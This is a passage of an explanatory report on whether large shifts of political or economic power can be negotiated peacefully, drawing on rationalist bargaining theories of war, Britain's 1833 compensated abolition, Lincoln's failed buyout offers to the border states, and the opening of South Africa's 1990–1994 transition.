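# Can large shifts of political or economic power be negotiated peacefully within a few years?

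## What it means to negotiate a transfer of power, and why bargaining fails

A transfer of power is a lasting change in who controls a government, an armed force or a large share of a society's wealth. Some transfers happen through conquest or revolution, and others are negotiated, as when a ruling group agrees to an election it expects to lose, an empire withdraws its troops, or owners accept payment for a form of property that the law is about to abolish. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied such bargains indirectly, by asking why wars happen, since war often follows when talks fail. Their theory took its present form in the 1990s, and other researchers have since applied it to coups, civil wars and the rivalry between the United States and China over advanced AI.

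Negotiating a transfer of power means settling its terms by agreement before force settles them. The parties may agree under threat, and the agreement may harm others. In 1769 Russian armies took Moldavia and Wallachia in a war with Turkey, and Austria, alarmed at Russia's growing power, came close to fighting. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) describes how the partition of Poland in 1772 kept Russia and Austria at peace by giving Austria Polish territory to make up for Russia's gains. A transfer can therefore be more or less peaceful, depending on how many people died and how far those who gave something up did so under threat.

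A short period means a few months to about five years. The upper limit is long compared with most wars between states but short compared with most civil wars. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites counts showing that 78 interstate wars fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, while 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

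### The puzzle of a costly war

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Both know this beforehand, so it is puzzling that they do not agree on the division the war would have produced and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. The political scientist James Fearon built the modern theory on this puzzle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) pointed out that leaders who expected to gain from a war could have gained more from a deal. Their expectation of gain is therefore not enough to explain the war, though many historians had thought it was.

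In his example, two sides are dividing $100. Either side can fight instead of bargaining, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side on average. Both sides therefore do better with any split that gives each more than $30, which in whole dollars means each gets between $31 and $69. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

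In general terms, suppose the stakes are worth 1, side A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would inflict losses of a on A and b on B, whoever wins. If neither side minds risk, A will accept any share above p − a, and B will accept any division that gives A less than p + b. The range of divisions that both prefer to war therefore has a width of a + b, and it shifts as p changes. A side whose chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.6 can demand about twice as much without fighting, and its opponent does better to concede than to fight. Power can change hands peacefully in this way, as the two sides adjust the terms to match the odds.

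Rivals usually settle. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2022), Chris Blattman, an economist and political scientist who studies violence, gave an example from two weeks into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when India accidentally launched a cruise missile at Pakistan and calm followed. He compared scholars who look only at wars to a doctor who makes bad diagnoses because he has only ever met terminally ill patients. Studying only failed negotiations carries the same risk, because whatever caused them to fail was probably also present in many that succeeded.

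### What each side knows and hides

Disagreement about the odds of victory can eliminate the bargaining range. If each side in the $100 example is certain it will win, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both.

Two reasonable people with the same facts should reach roughly the same estimate. Fearon concludes that, among fully rational leaders, disagreement must come from private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to misstate. Without a reason to misstate it, the sides could simply tell each other what they knew. They don't, because each also wants a good deal. Suppose a government could announce, before hearing any demand, which interests it would fight for. If a tough announcement brought a milder demand, every government would make one, including those that would never fight, so the listener would learn nothing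 and the risk of war would stay the same.

Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, give a numerical example of the difficulty. Country A is either strong, with a 3/4 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 1/4 chance, and country B cannot tell which. A deal that is certain to avoid war must give A what a strong A would demand, which is nearly 3/4 of the stakes. A weak A would accept the same offer without revealing its weakness. B would be left with little more than 1/4, although on average it would win half the time. If war costs each side less than 1/8 of the stakes, B does better by fighting than by offering that deal.

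The 1904 war between Russia and Japan fits the pattern well. Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, and they repeatedly rejected Japanese compromises through 1903. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service and knew how far its army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge in the negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing enough of the war plan to convince them would have ruined it.

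Governments can make their threats more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking a leader's reputation at home. These signals work because they are dangerous, so trying to show resolve can itself start a war.

It is unclear how far private information explains why bargaining fails. A war that starts because the sides don't know who is stronger should end once the fighting has shown them, but many such wars continue. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years the two sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve quite well, yet keep fighting. Powell also thinks missing information is an odd explanation for the events of the 1930s. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims and made larger and larger concessions to find out whether any would satisfy him. It went to war when it was less uncertain, because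 its leaders had come to believe he was someone they would rather fight than accommodate. Fearon argues that if secrets about military strength mattered much, diplomatic records should show leaders reasoning that an opponent's firmness meant their own chances were worse than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance, and suspected that misjudgement of a complicated world might explain more disagreements about strength than secrecy does.

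### Promises that nobody can enforce

A deal can fail even when both sides have all the relevant information. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer leaving each other alone to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to keep the peace. Expecting to meet again does not help, because a dead man cannot retaliate. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nobody can prevent that. The sheriff is an enforcer, a third party that can detect and punish violations. States and the parties to a civil war or revolution rarely have one.

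The most important form of this problem arises when one side (the rising side) is expected to gain power and the other (the declining side) to lose it. While it is weak, the rising side would gladly promise moderation in return for being left alone. Once strong, it will be able to demand more, and the declining side will have to give way. Knowing this, the declining side may start a preventive war to avoid bargaining later from a weaker position. Fearon argues that it may do so even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would later have to accept. It need not distrust the other side's character either, since any government in the rising side's position would have the same reason to break its promise.

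Fearon's main example is the outbreak of war in 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power and what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but Fearon writes that such a promise would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". In his account, this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but led to war only in combination with misjudgement of Russian and British resolve.

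More recently, *Putin's Preventive War* found Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine consistent with the same logic, and listed China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 among earlier cases. This is a weak test, however, because nearly any declining power that starts a war will fit the description. Declining powers that did not attack are harder for the theory to explain.

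A concession can be dangerous if it shifts power to the other side, which can then demand more. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more. Both countries would have preferred a limited deal to the Winter War that followed.

Fearon considered a third obstacle, stakes that cannot be divided, but gave it little weight. In 1870, for example, France and Prussia went to war after a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold. But governments can add money or other issues to a bargain, and people with an indivisible prize can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families are said to have done with construction contracts. Powell argues that war over an indivisible object is already a lottery, and a destructive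 one, so both sides would do better to hold a draw with the same odds. But without a court to enforce the result, as there is in binding arbitration between two firms, the loser might refuse to accept it. Powell therefore treats an indivisible stake as another commitment problem, and counts two basic reasons for bargaining failure where Fearon counted three.

### How large a shift a deal can survive

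Governments have always had secrets and have nearly always lacked anyone to enforce their agreements, yet they are usually at peace, so something else must explain why some bargains hold and others collapse. For commitment problems, Powell derived a condition that separates the two and that researchers could in principle measure.

Two sides share a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period. Both discount the future by a factor δ, slightly below 1, so a benefit next period is worth δ times the same benefit now. The whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Side 1 is rising and side 2 is declining. M₁(t) is what side 1 could secure by fighting at time t, and M₂(t) is what side 2 could secure.

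To keep the peace now, side 1 must leave side 2 with at least M₂(t). The most it can hand over in the current period is everything, which is 1. Its promises about the future have a ceiling. From the next period it will be able to secure M₁(t+1) by force, so nobody will believe a promise to live on less than that. What it can credibly leave to side 2 from then on is B − M₁(t+1), discounted by one period. Side 2 therefore prefers to fight if

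M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)].

Because 1 + δB equals B, moving the terms around and subtracting M₁(t) from both sides gives

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power over one period exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is whatever remains of the total after each side has received as much as it could win by fighting. Full information and goodwill do not prevent this.

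The condition becomes very simple in one case. Let war destroy a fraction d of the stakes, and let the rising side's chance of winning jump once, from p to p + D. The surplus is then the part that war would destroy. If both sides are very patient, so that δ is close to 1, they fight when

D(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, any jump in probability larger than about 0.11 leads to war. The jump has to exceed 0.25 if war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, and 0.5 if it would destroy a third. If war would destroy half or more, no jump is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

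Powell finds the same condition in several different-looking models, including Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of coups and the extension of the vote. The condition also applies to surprise attack. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, and being struck first lowers it by f, a side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike, which amounts to a shift of 2f in its chance of winning. Where war destroys a fifth of the stakes, a first-strike advantage of more than 0.125 leaves no deal that both sides can trust.

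Power seldom shifts all at once, so the following figures show the effects of a gradual rise. They are this report's own calculations, based on Powell's assumptions. War destroys 20% of the stakes, and the yearly discount factor is 0.95. The declining side makes the offers and can take the entire yearly flow for as long as the transition lasts. The rising side starts with a 0.3 chance of winning a war. All values are yearly averages, on a scale where 1 means receiving everything forever.

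Suppose the winner of a war keeps 80% of the stakes. If the declining side fights at once, it wins with probability 0.7, so war is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to it. If it keeps the peace, the rising side's chance of winning climbs steadily to 0.6 over T years. The declining side takes everything during those years, then must concede what the rising side could by then win in a war, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, peace is worth 1 − 0.48 × 0.95^T to the declining side. If the rising side's chance climbs to 0.9 instead, the concession is 0.72 and peace is worth 1 − 0.72 × 0.95^T.

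| Length of the climb | Fighting now | Peace, climb to 0.6 | Peace, climb to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.56 | 0.544 | 0.316 |
| 2 years | 0.56 | 0.567 | 0.350 |
| 5 years | 0.56 | 0.629 | 0.443 |
| 9 years | 0.56 | 0.697 | 0.546 |
| 10 years | 0.56 | 0.713 | 0.569 |

Bargaining can stay peaceful only if the smaller rise takes at least two years and the larger one at least ten. A peaceful bargain can accommodate a rise from 0.3 to at most about 0.71 within five years.

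These are minimum times, since few declining sides could take everything while they waited. At the thresholds, the rising side would tolerate the other side taking everything, because waiting is initially worth about 0.43 to it, compared with 0.24 from an immediate war. If war destroyed 30% of the stakes, the larger climb would need five years instead of ten. A more patient declining side is harder to satisfy, because a few good years count for less with it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the smaller climb needs nine years. Nobody observes these quantities precisely, so the exact thresholds matter less than how much they change with the assumptions.

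The last column also shows that the total size of a shift matters as well as its speed. A climb from 0.3 to 0.9 over nine years adds less than 0.07 a year. With the same costs and discounting, a jump completed in a single year would have to exceed about 0.28 to cause a war. The declining side still fights during the slower climb, because the small steps add up to a future that it cannot accept. Krainin (2015) established the general result that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, and showed that the war may come only after a delay. If everyone expects a large jump in five years' time, with no change before then, the declining side will wait until the last year to fight, because it can enjoy its good position in the meantime. A quiet start to a transition is therefore poor evidence that the parties have solved their problem. Krainin's result also links the bargaining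 models to power transition theory, an older school that explained great wars by the long rise and decline of states.

War can break out even when power isn't shifting. Powell points out that if both sides must stay heavily armed indefinitely to deter each other, one of them may prefer to fight once and end the expense. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. A settlement that leaves both sides heavily armed can therefore fail because of the cost of maintaining it.

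### Bargaining over the sources of power

In the models so far, the two sides bargain over benefits and take their future strength as given. Chadefaux questions this assumption. If the rising side's future strength is the problem, that side can offer to give some of it up. In the example above, a side whose chance of winning would rise to 0.9 within a year could give away enough arms to limit it to 0.57. The declining side would then keep the peace, and the rising side would still end up much better off than if it had fought.

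In his two-period model, an offer now divides both the territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. Giving up resources in the first period changes what the rising side can demand in the second, so its promise becomes believable without an enforcer. War never occurs in this model, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. A shift in power between two parties therefore cannot explain war on its own, and one also has to explain what stopped them from bargaining over it.

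Chadefaux gives examples of governments bargaining over power to avoid war, as in the model. In the eighteenth century Choiseul, a French minister, limited France's rebuilt navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In 1951 France, West Germany and their partners put coal and steel, the materials of war, under a common High Authority. It could inspect and levy fines but could not physically force anyone to comply, and its main value to the members was early warning. West Germany could keep growing without its neighbours having to guess what the growth was for. The examples show that states bargain over power, but not that war would have come otherwise. Chadefaux's suggestion that many more such bargains happen silently, when governments hold back from arming, is plausible but very hard to check.

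Chadefaux also explains why such bargains fail. One reason is that no one can surrender morale, experience or technical knowledge. He thinks this is a less serious problem than it seems, because these assets win wars only in combination with material ones, which a government can cut. Another reason is that some kinds of strength can't be given up gradually. A country either has its first nuclear weapon or does not, and a concession of that size may be too small to reassure the opponent, or so large that it puts the country making it in danger instead.

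Wealth poses a deeper difficulty because it is itself a source of power. A country with a growing economy can scrap its warships and build new ones later, so it could reassure its neighbours for good only by growing more slowly. China, in Chadefaux's example, might well refuse to do that. When power comes from wealth, the result that war never occurs no longer holds, at least if the two sides value the future differently. A patient declining side will want large concessions now, and an impatient rising side will not make them. Chadefaux speculates that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy would be the most dangerous pair, assuming autocrats are more patient, but admits that nobody can observe a government's patience well enough to test this.

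Third parties make bargaining harder still, because arms that a country gives up to calm one neighbour can no longer hold off another. In a three-country version of the model, the middle country may be better off fighting the neighbour it has outgrown than weakening itself against the other one. Chadefaux left alliances out of that version, so the result shows only that this obstacle can exist.

Splitting a transfer into small steps prevents fighting only if each step shifts power slightly. Fearon later modelled two states bargaining over land that determines their future strength, and found that they never fight if each piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. Powell reworked the model and showed that when one piece contains a mountain pass or a river line, conceding it can shift those odds enough to cause a war.

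### Leaders, spoilers and deadlines

These explanations treat each side as a single rational person. Fearon made this assumption deliberately and said that what it leaves out is very important in practice. Particular people make decisions about power, and they may gain from a war that ruins their country. Blattman lists unaccountable leaders first among his five causes of war, because they suffer little of the harm it does. In a small model by Powell, a faction in power can accept a settlement or fight, and winning a war would improve its chances of staying in office. The faction may then prefer war, which leaves less to divide but could give it a larger share. Its domestic rivals could in principle prevent the war by promising the faction a good share after it loses office, but they would have no reason to keep that promise once they held power. This is the same commitment problem, now within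 the state. War is more likely when victory is more certain, fighting destroys less, and control of the state is worth more.

Pride, revenge and faith fit the theory less easily. A leader who wants glory can still weigh it against the losses of war, and Jackson and Morelli argue that many wars of religion were largely contests over territory and autonomy. They make an exception for leaders who believe they are only carrying out a divine command, since no offer can change their minds. Blattman adds that bargaining can also fail because leaders are overconfident, underestimating the losses of war and overestimating their chances of victory.

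Each side also contains many people who can stop a deal. A veto player is a person or body whose consent a decision needs, and a spoiler is a group, inside or outside the talks, that uses violence or a veto to wreck the result. Jackson and Morelli describe the Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestinians in these terms. Each party consisted of several constituencies, and when there are enough of them, some coalition may be able to upset any agreement. Arms limits meet similar opposition because weapons and territory carry prestige. Many right-wing politicians and the army in Japan regarded the London naval agreement of 1930 as treason, and that year someone tried to assassinate Prime Minister Hamaguchi, whose government had accepted it. Even a leader who survives such opposition cannot bind a successor, so the other side has another reason to doubt a schedule that runs for years.

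Finally, the parties may run out of time. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, avoided asking London directly what it would do, because the question would have revealed how firmly he was backing Austria. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary, Grey, did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. By then, military and diplomatic moves had made it harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

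## Ending slavery by purchase: Britain in 1833 and the United States in 1861–1862

One way to settle with a group that stands to lose power is to pay it. In 1833 the British Parliament bought out slaveholders in its colonies, and they took the money. In 1861 and 1862 President Abraham Lincoln offered payment to the slave states that had stayed loyal in the American Civil War, but they refused. Slaves were the largest asset of the planters who dominated the West Indies and the American South, so abolition threatened their political position as well as their wealth.

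### Britain's £20 million

Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in August 1833, and it came into force a year later. The preamble calls for compensation to those "hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves", without calling them owners (Irish Statute Book, *Slavery Abolition Act 1833*). The Treasury could borrow up to £20 million for the payments. Goldin (1973), in *The Economics of Emancipation*, put this at about a twentieth of Britain's national product and thought it probably too little to compensate the owners in full. Historians commonly put it at about 40% of a year's government spending. The £20 million came to about £25 for each of the roughly 800,000 people freed.

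The owners also received several more years of labour. Children under six went free at once, but everyone else had to serve an "apprenticeship" of four to six years. According to King's Collections, apprentices worked for their former owners without pay for three quarters of the week and earned wages only in the remaining quarter. They stayed tied to the estates, as the British National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* explains, but they could buy their release even against the employer's will. Employers could not split up families or send people to another colony. Goldin takes the detail of these rules, and the officials Britain sent to enforce them, as evidence that Parliament foresaw that owners would have reason to work apprentices harder before losing them on a fixed date. The longest terms would have run to 1840, but abolitionists campaigned against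 the system, the colonial legislatures gave it up early, and full freedom came on 1 August 1838.

Enslaved people took no part in the negotiations and received no compensation. Their limited influence came largely from revolt. In December 1831 about 60,000 of them rebelled in Jamaica, and the authorities killed several hundred, many by execution after the fighting. EBSCO's *1833, Act on the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* lists rebellions in three Caribbean colonies, falling returns from the Atlantic trade, and abolitionist pressure among the reasons Parliament acted. The killings in Jamaica contradict the claim in Econlib's *Slavery, Compensation, and the Limits of Economics* that British abolition came without bloodshed.

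The planters had meanwhile lost much of their protection in London. The Reform Act of 1832 removed many of the old pro-slavery members from Parliament (The Week, *How slavery was finally abolished across the British Empire*). Colonial legislatures had resisted ending slavery, but Parliament could overrule them. By 1833 the planters were bargaining mainly over the terms of abolition.

### Lincoln's offers

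American slaveholders were in a far stronger position than Caribbean planters. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Economics of the Civil War* values American slaves at about $3 billion, between 12% and 15% of the country's wealth. In the eleven states that formed the Confederacy, one person in three was enslaved. American slaveholders also had a constitutional defence that the planters lacked. Lincoln accepted that in peacetime only a state could abolish slavery within its borders, so the federal government could offer a state money for abolition but still needed its legislature's consent.

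Lincoln began with Delaware, a loyal state with only 1,798 slaves. In the autumn of 1861 he drafted bills for gradual emancipation, with the federal government sharing the cost, and asked friends there to put them to the legislature. The historian John Hope Franklin, quoted in Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's collection *Compensated Emancipation*, found that there was too much opposition even to introduce the bills.

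On 6 March 1862 Lincoln widened the offer, asking Congress to promise aid to any state that adopted gradual emancipation. In his *Letter to James A. McDougal*, a California senator, he calculated that paying $400 for each slave in Delaware would cost $719,200, less than half a day's spending on a war that cost $2 million a day. Adding Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and the capital brought the total to 432,622 people and about $173 million, less than 87 days of war spending. In his example, a state would end slavery by 1 January 1882 and receive the money as federal bonds in twenty yearly instalments.

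Congress passed the resolution, but most border-state members did not vote for it. According to Mr. Lincoln and Freedom, some claimed to read it as a threat of compulsory emancipation if they refused. Lincoln called the border-state members to the White House on 12 July and made an appeal, which the Freedmen and Southern Society Project reproduces in *The President to Congressional Representatives from the Border States*. He argued that if the loyal slave states gave up slavery, the Confederates would lose hope of winning them over and the war would end sooner. If the war went on, slavery in those states would disappear anyway through "mere friction and abrasion", and the owners would receive nothing in return.

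Two days later, twenty of the twenty-eight members turned Lincoln down. In *Border State Congressmen to Abraham Lincoln*, Calvert, Menzies and eighteen others called the plan hasty and an intrusion on their states' rights. They estimated that buying the slaves of six states at $300 each would cost $359 million and sending the freed people abroad another $119 million, which they thought the Treasury could not afford. They also pointed out that Congress had set aside no money for the offer, and that the Senate had almost unanimously rejected a Kentucky senator's motion to provide $500,000. "We cannot trust any thing to the contingencies of future legislation," they wrote. They said their states would consider the proposal if Congress gave Lincoln enough money to carry it out.

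That same day, Lincoln sent Congress a draft bill to pay any state that abolished slavery (*Message from President Lincoln*). Congress adjourned within days without passing it. In a reply that the Wellsburg Herald printed as *Minority Response of Border State Representatives to the President*, seven other border-state members had meanwhile promised to ask their people to consider the plan. No state accepted the offer, and by the end of 1865 slavery had ended in all of them without a buyout.

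Congress did pay to free enslaved people in Washington, D.C., which it governed directly. The city council denounced the plan, but the Senate passed it by 29 votes to 14 and the House by 92 to 38, and Lincoln signed it on 16 April 1862. Owners who swore loyalty to the Union could claim compensation averaging no more than $300 for each person freed. The US National Archives' *The District of Columbia Emancipation Act* reports 930 successful petitions covering 2,989 people.

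According to Civil War Washington's *Emancipation in the District of Columbia*, the commissioners setting the payments hired a Baltimore slave dealer, Bernard Campbell, and asked him to work from prewar values because the market had collapsed. Campbell himself had bought nobody since May 1861. By this account the appropriation covered about a third of the slaves' value, while Goldin puts it at slightly less than half of their 1860 price. Most owners applied anyway. One called the act "the only hope we can reasonably indulge" of getting anything. Lincoln had urged the same reasoning on the border states.

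### The price of a buyout and the cost of the war

Goldin estimated that buying the freedom of every slave in the United States in 1860 would have cost $2.7 billion. She took prices from a sample of New Orleans bills of sale and adjusted them for age. If the government had paid in thirty-year bonds at 6%, it would have needed about $195 million a year in taxes, or $7.25 for each white American, which was about 5% of average income. Also exempting southerners from the tax would have raised it to $9.66 for everyone else. An earlier estimate by Louis Rose was about $1 billion higher, partly because it used prices that Goldin considered too high.

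Goldin assumed that buying all enslaved people's freedom at once would not drive up the price, because they would join the free workforce and the supply of labour would stay the same. That is doubtful, since many freed people worked shorter hours after the war. Her estimate of $2.7 billion also left out bargaining. If both sides had known what a war would cost, the South could have held out for much more than the market price, so the estimate is closer to a minimum than to a forecast of the price they would have agreed on.

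Goldin and Lewis (1975), in *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War*, estimated the war's cost in two ways. For the direct cost, they added up military spending, destroyed property and the lost earnings of the dead and wounded, and discounted everything to mid-1861 at 6% a year. Confederate records were so poor that Goldin and Lewis had to assume a southern soldier cost as much in wages as a northern one and half as much in equipment. For the indirect cost, they compared what Americans consumed up to 1909 with what they would have consumed if growth had continued at about its prewar rate.

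| Billions of 1860 dollars | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | 3.4 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Indirect cost | 5.2 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Indirect cost, assuming slower growth without war and a slower wartime fall in consumption | 2.3 | 7.8 | 10.1 |

The direct figure is better to compare with a buyout because the indirect figure includes the economic effects of emancipation itself, many of which would also have followed a purchase. Goldin and Lewis attribute up to $1.96 billion of the indirect figure to freed people working less, which was a gain for those who chose to. Even by the direct measure, the war cost about two and a half times the slaves' market value. This comparison understates the war's waste, because a buyout would have transferred money from taxpayers to owners rather than destroying it.

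That study assumed about 618,000 deaths, but *New Estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records* (Barceló, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) estimates 698,000, with a range of about 647,000 to 749,000. The paper compares deaths among young native-born white men and women between the 1860 and 1870 censuses, and measures how far the gap between them exceeded the gap in the decades before and after. It then adds estimates for immigrants and Black Union soldiers. About 13% of native-born white men of military age died in the core Confederate states, compared with 5% in the North. The new total would raise Goldin and Lewis's direct cost by only about $0.2 billion, because their method counts a death as lost wages. Downs (2012) objected that such counts leave out former slaves who died during the war, and thought the full toll would probably exceed a million.

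### Why the owners would not sell

Slaveholders accepted payment in the British colonies and in Washington, where a legislature could free their slaves without their consent. They withheld consent where the law required it. The payments made defeat easier for people who had already lost their veto, which is different from persuading a ruling group to give up a veto it still holds.

Cost was an obstacle. Goldin's estimate of $2.7 billion was about 60% of a year's national income, compared with about 5% in Britain. The federal government spent only about $63 million in 1860, so the yearly bond payments would have been three times its budget. This helps explain why no administration proposed a general buyout before the war, although Union governments then spent about $2.3 billion fighting it. Cost cannot explain the failure to buy out slaveholders in Delaware, where doing so would have cost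 less than half a day of the war.

Delaware fits better with the idea that owners expected slavery to last. Slave prices rose by about 5% a year in the 1850s, after adjusting for inflation, which would not have happened if buyers had expected the law to abolish slavery soon. The historian LaWanda Cox argued that even in 1862 slavery's end did not look certain, so Lincoln's warning carried less force then than it does in hindsight. Timing was also a problem. Lincoln told a Missouri congressman that he wanted an answer before the Union won more battles, because after a victory the border states might think the rebellion was finished and see no need to act. But defeats would have made the Confederacy, and slavery with it, look more durable.

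Most slaveholding states had left the Union before Lincoln made any offer. Seven seceded between his election and inauguration, although his party had promised only to keep slavery out of the western territories. Lincoln expected that policy to lead eventually to slavery's "ultimate extinction", and the planters could see that a growing free-state majority might go further. This was a commitment problem, since no president could bind a later Congress. Border-state members of Congress thought the rebellion drew its strength from this fear of what the federal government would do. Opponents of emancipation in Washington, D.C. had a similar fear. They called it an "entering wedge", and the *Evening Star*, a local newspaper, warned that a government able to free slaves could also let them vote and sit on juries. Republicans in Congress did intend to extend these rights, and soon did so.

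Still, fear of losing power is not enough to explain a war this destructive. By Goldin and Lewis's direct measure, the South lost $3.3 billion, more than all the slaves in the country had been worth. In Powell's model, two well-informed sides would not fight over a shift in power, however large, if war destroyed more than half of what they were dividing. So either the secessionists badly misjudged the war or they were defending more than the market value of their slaves, and probably both. Many people in 1861 expected a short war, and slavery gave white southerners rank and political control that bonds could not replace.

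The lack of a trusted guarantor also mattered. British owners had a claim on an established Treasury, under an Act that named the sum and provided for the borrowing, whereas the border states had a resolution with no money attached. This was the only obstacle whose removal, according to their representatives, would change what they did. Even then, they had promised only to consider the plan, and Congress never tested that promise by providing the money.

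Moral objections to putting a price on people seem to have been less of an obstacle than one might expect. Senator Samuel Pomeroy of Kansas argued that if Congress compensated anyone in Washington, it should be the slaves. Charles Sumner of Massachusetts thought the payment unjust but defended it as a ransom, the only practical way to get a majority, and the bill passed easily. The slaveholding side's refusal on principle was harder to overcome. Border-state congressmen insisted on a right to hold slaves and dreaded a large free Black population in their states. An abolitionist had observed as early as 1842 that the South made "a point of honor" of defending slavery in the capital, as proof of its control over the government.

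### Peace for whom?

A deal that avoided the war would not have ended the violence of slavery, which depended on whipping, forced sale and the break-up of families. Lincoln's example would have let slavery continue until 1882, seventeen years after it actually ended. Under one gradual plan whose cost Goldin estimated, nobody would have been freed before 1885. Both plans would look entirely peaceful if we counted only battlefield deaths.

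The economists Richard Hornbeck and Trevon Logan have tried to value what the enslaved lost. Chicago Booth explains that their lowest estimate starts from the roughly $60 a year that a slave produced for an owner. Even $100 a year was generally too little to make free people accept the same gang labour, so slavery cost the economy at least $40 per person each year, or about $160 million for four million people. At that rate, about forty years of slavery would match the direct cost of the war. Their highest estimate, which puts a value on the loss of freedom itself, equals about 35% of national output, and at that rate a little over four years would match it. The comparison is rough, because Goldin and Lewis counted the war's dead only as lost wages, and a fuller value for those lives would raise the cost of the war as well. But the enslaved were not consulted, and whether a slow buyout was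 better than the war depends heavily on how one counts their losses.

Leaving enslaved people out of the deals also made the deals easier to cheat on. New York passed a gradual emancipation law in 1799. Goldin calculates that by 1820 the state had about 19,000 fewer slaves than natural growth would have produced, though the law had not yet freed anyone. Owners had released some and abandoned others as children, and one historian of New York slavery believed they had smuggled many to the South, where an able-bodied slave brought a profit of £40. In Washington, sales of slaves to the Gulf Coast increased in 1850 while Congress was debating a ban on the city's slave trade.

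Washington's enslaved residents eventually gained some legal standing. More than 150 owners never filed for compensation, many because they were openly disloyal or lived in Maryland, which left the people they held without papers. On 12 July 1862, the day of Lincoln's appeal to the border states, Congress allowed those people to petition for themselves. The commissioners gave Black and white witnesses' testimony equal weight and approved 86% of the 166 petitions. The government charged successful applicants fifty cents for a certificate of freedom.

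## South Africa's transfer of power, 1990–1994

South Africa's white minority gave up control of the state in little more than four years, while its army was still undefeated. Slaveholders in the American South, by contrast, had gone to war rather than wait to lose control of the state. Since 1948 the National Party had built apartheid, a system of racial separation that kept South Africa's black majority out of the national parliament. The party negotiated the handover of power with the African National Congress (ANC), a liberation movement that white governments had banned for thirty years. About 14,000 people died in political violence during the talks.

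### Why a ruling group gives away votes

Rich minorities have often granted the vote to poor majorities, even though those majorities will probably tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explained this as a commitment problem. People without votes can sometimes threaten a revolution, but only when they are organised and the government is weak. The elite can offer them money at such times, but everyone knows it will have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. Votes are harder to take back because, as Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) point out in *Our Argument*, parties and trade unions grow up around elections and then have something to lose if a coup ends elections.

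In their model, the poor get a chance to revolt each year with probability q. A revolt always succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing, but it also destroys part of the economy. The rich can prevent it by permanently extending the vote, or by keeping power and paying transfers while the danger lasts. Taxes have a ceiling because people taxed too heavily move their work out of the taxable economy.

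Suppose average income is 1, the poor are 80% of the population and earn 0.5 each, the tax ceiling is 40%, and a revolution would destroy half the economy. In a democracy that taxes at the ceiling and shares the proceeds equally, a poor person gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7 a year. After a revolution the same person gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. If the elite keeps power and pays the maximum transfer only in dangerous years, then with a discount factor of 0.95 its promise is worth

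0.7 − 0.19(1 − q)

a year to a poor person deciding whether to revolt. That is less than 0.625 whenever q is below about 0.61. An elite that faces danger one year in five therefore cannot buy peace with transfers alone, but one that faces it seven years in ten can. Democracy cuts a rich person's income from 3 to 2.2, which is still far better than losing everything.

A frequent threat therefore makes the vote less necessary, because the elite has to keep making transfers. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, created a welfare state. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to the paper under the same title. The arithmetic above shows only when transfers are not enough, not when the vote will come. If the threat arises one year in five, poor people who expect to win the vote at the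 next crisis would accept one round of transfers and wait.

South Africa's government had given black citizens reason to distrust its promises. After the Soweto uprising of 1976, it announced that it would stop creating "homelands", the nominally independent territories to which it assigned black citizens, but it created two more when the unrest died down. It legalised black trade unions, and in 1984 it gave people it classed as Indian and Coloured their own chambers of parliament, but Africans still had no vote. In 1985 political violence killed 879 people and 240,000 workers went on strike. The government declared a state of emergency in 1986, the United States imposed sanctions, and investors took money out of the country. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, concluded that whites would get better terms if they negotiated while their government was still dominant. The fear of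 a weaker future, which can lead governments to start preventive wars, led him to negotiate.

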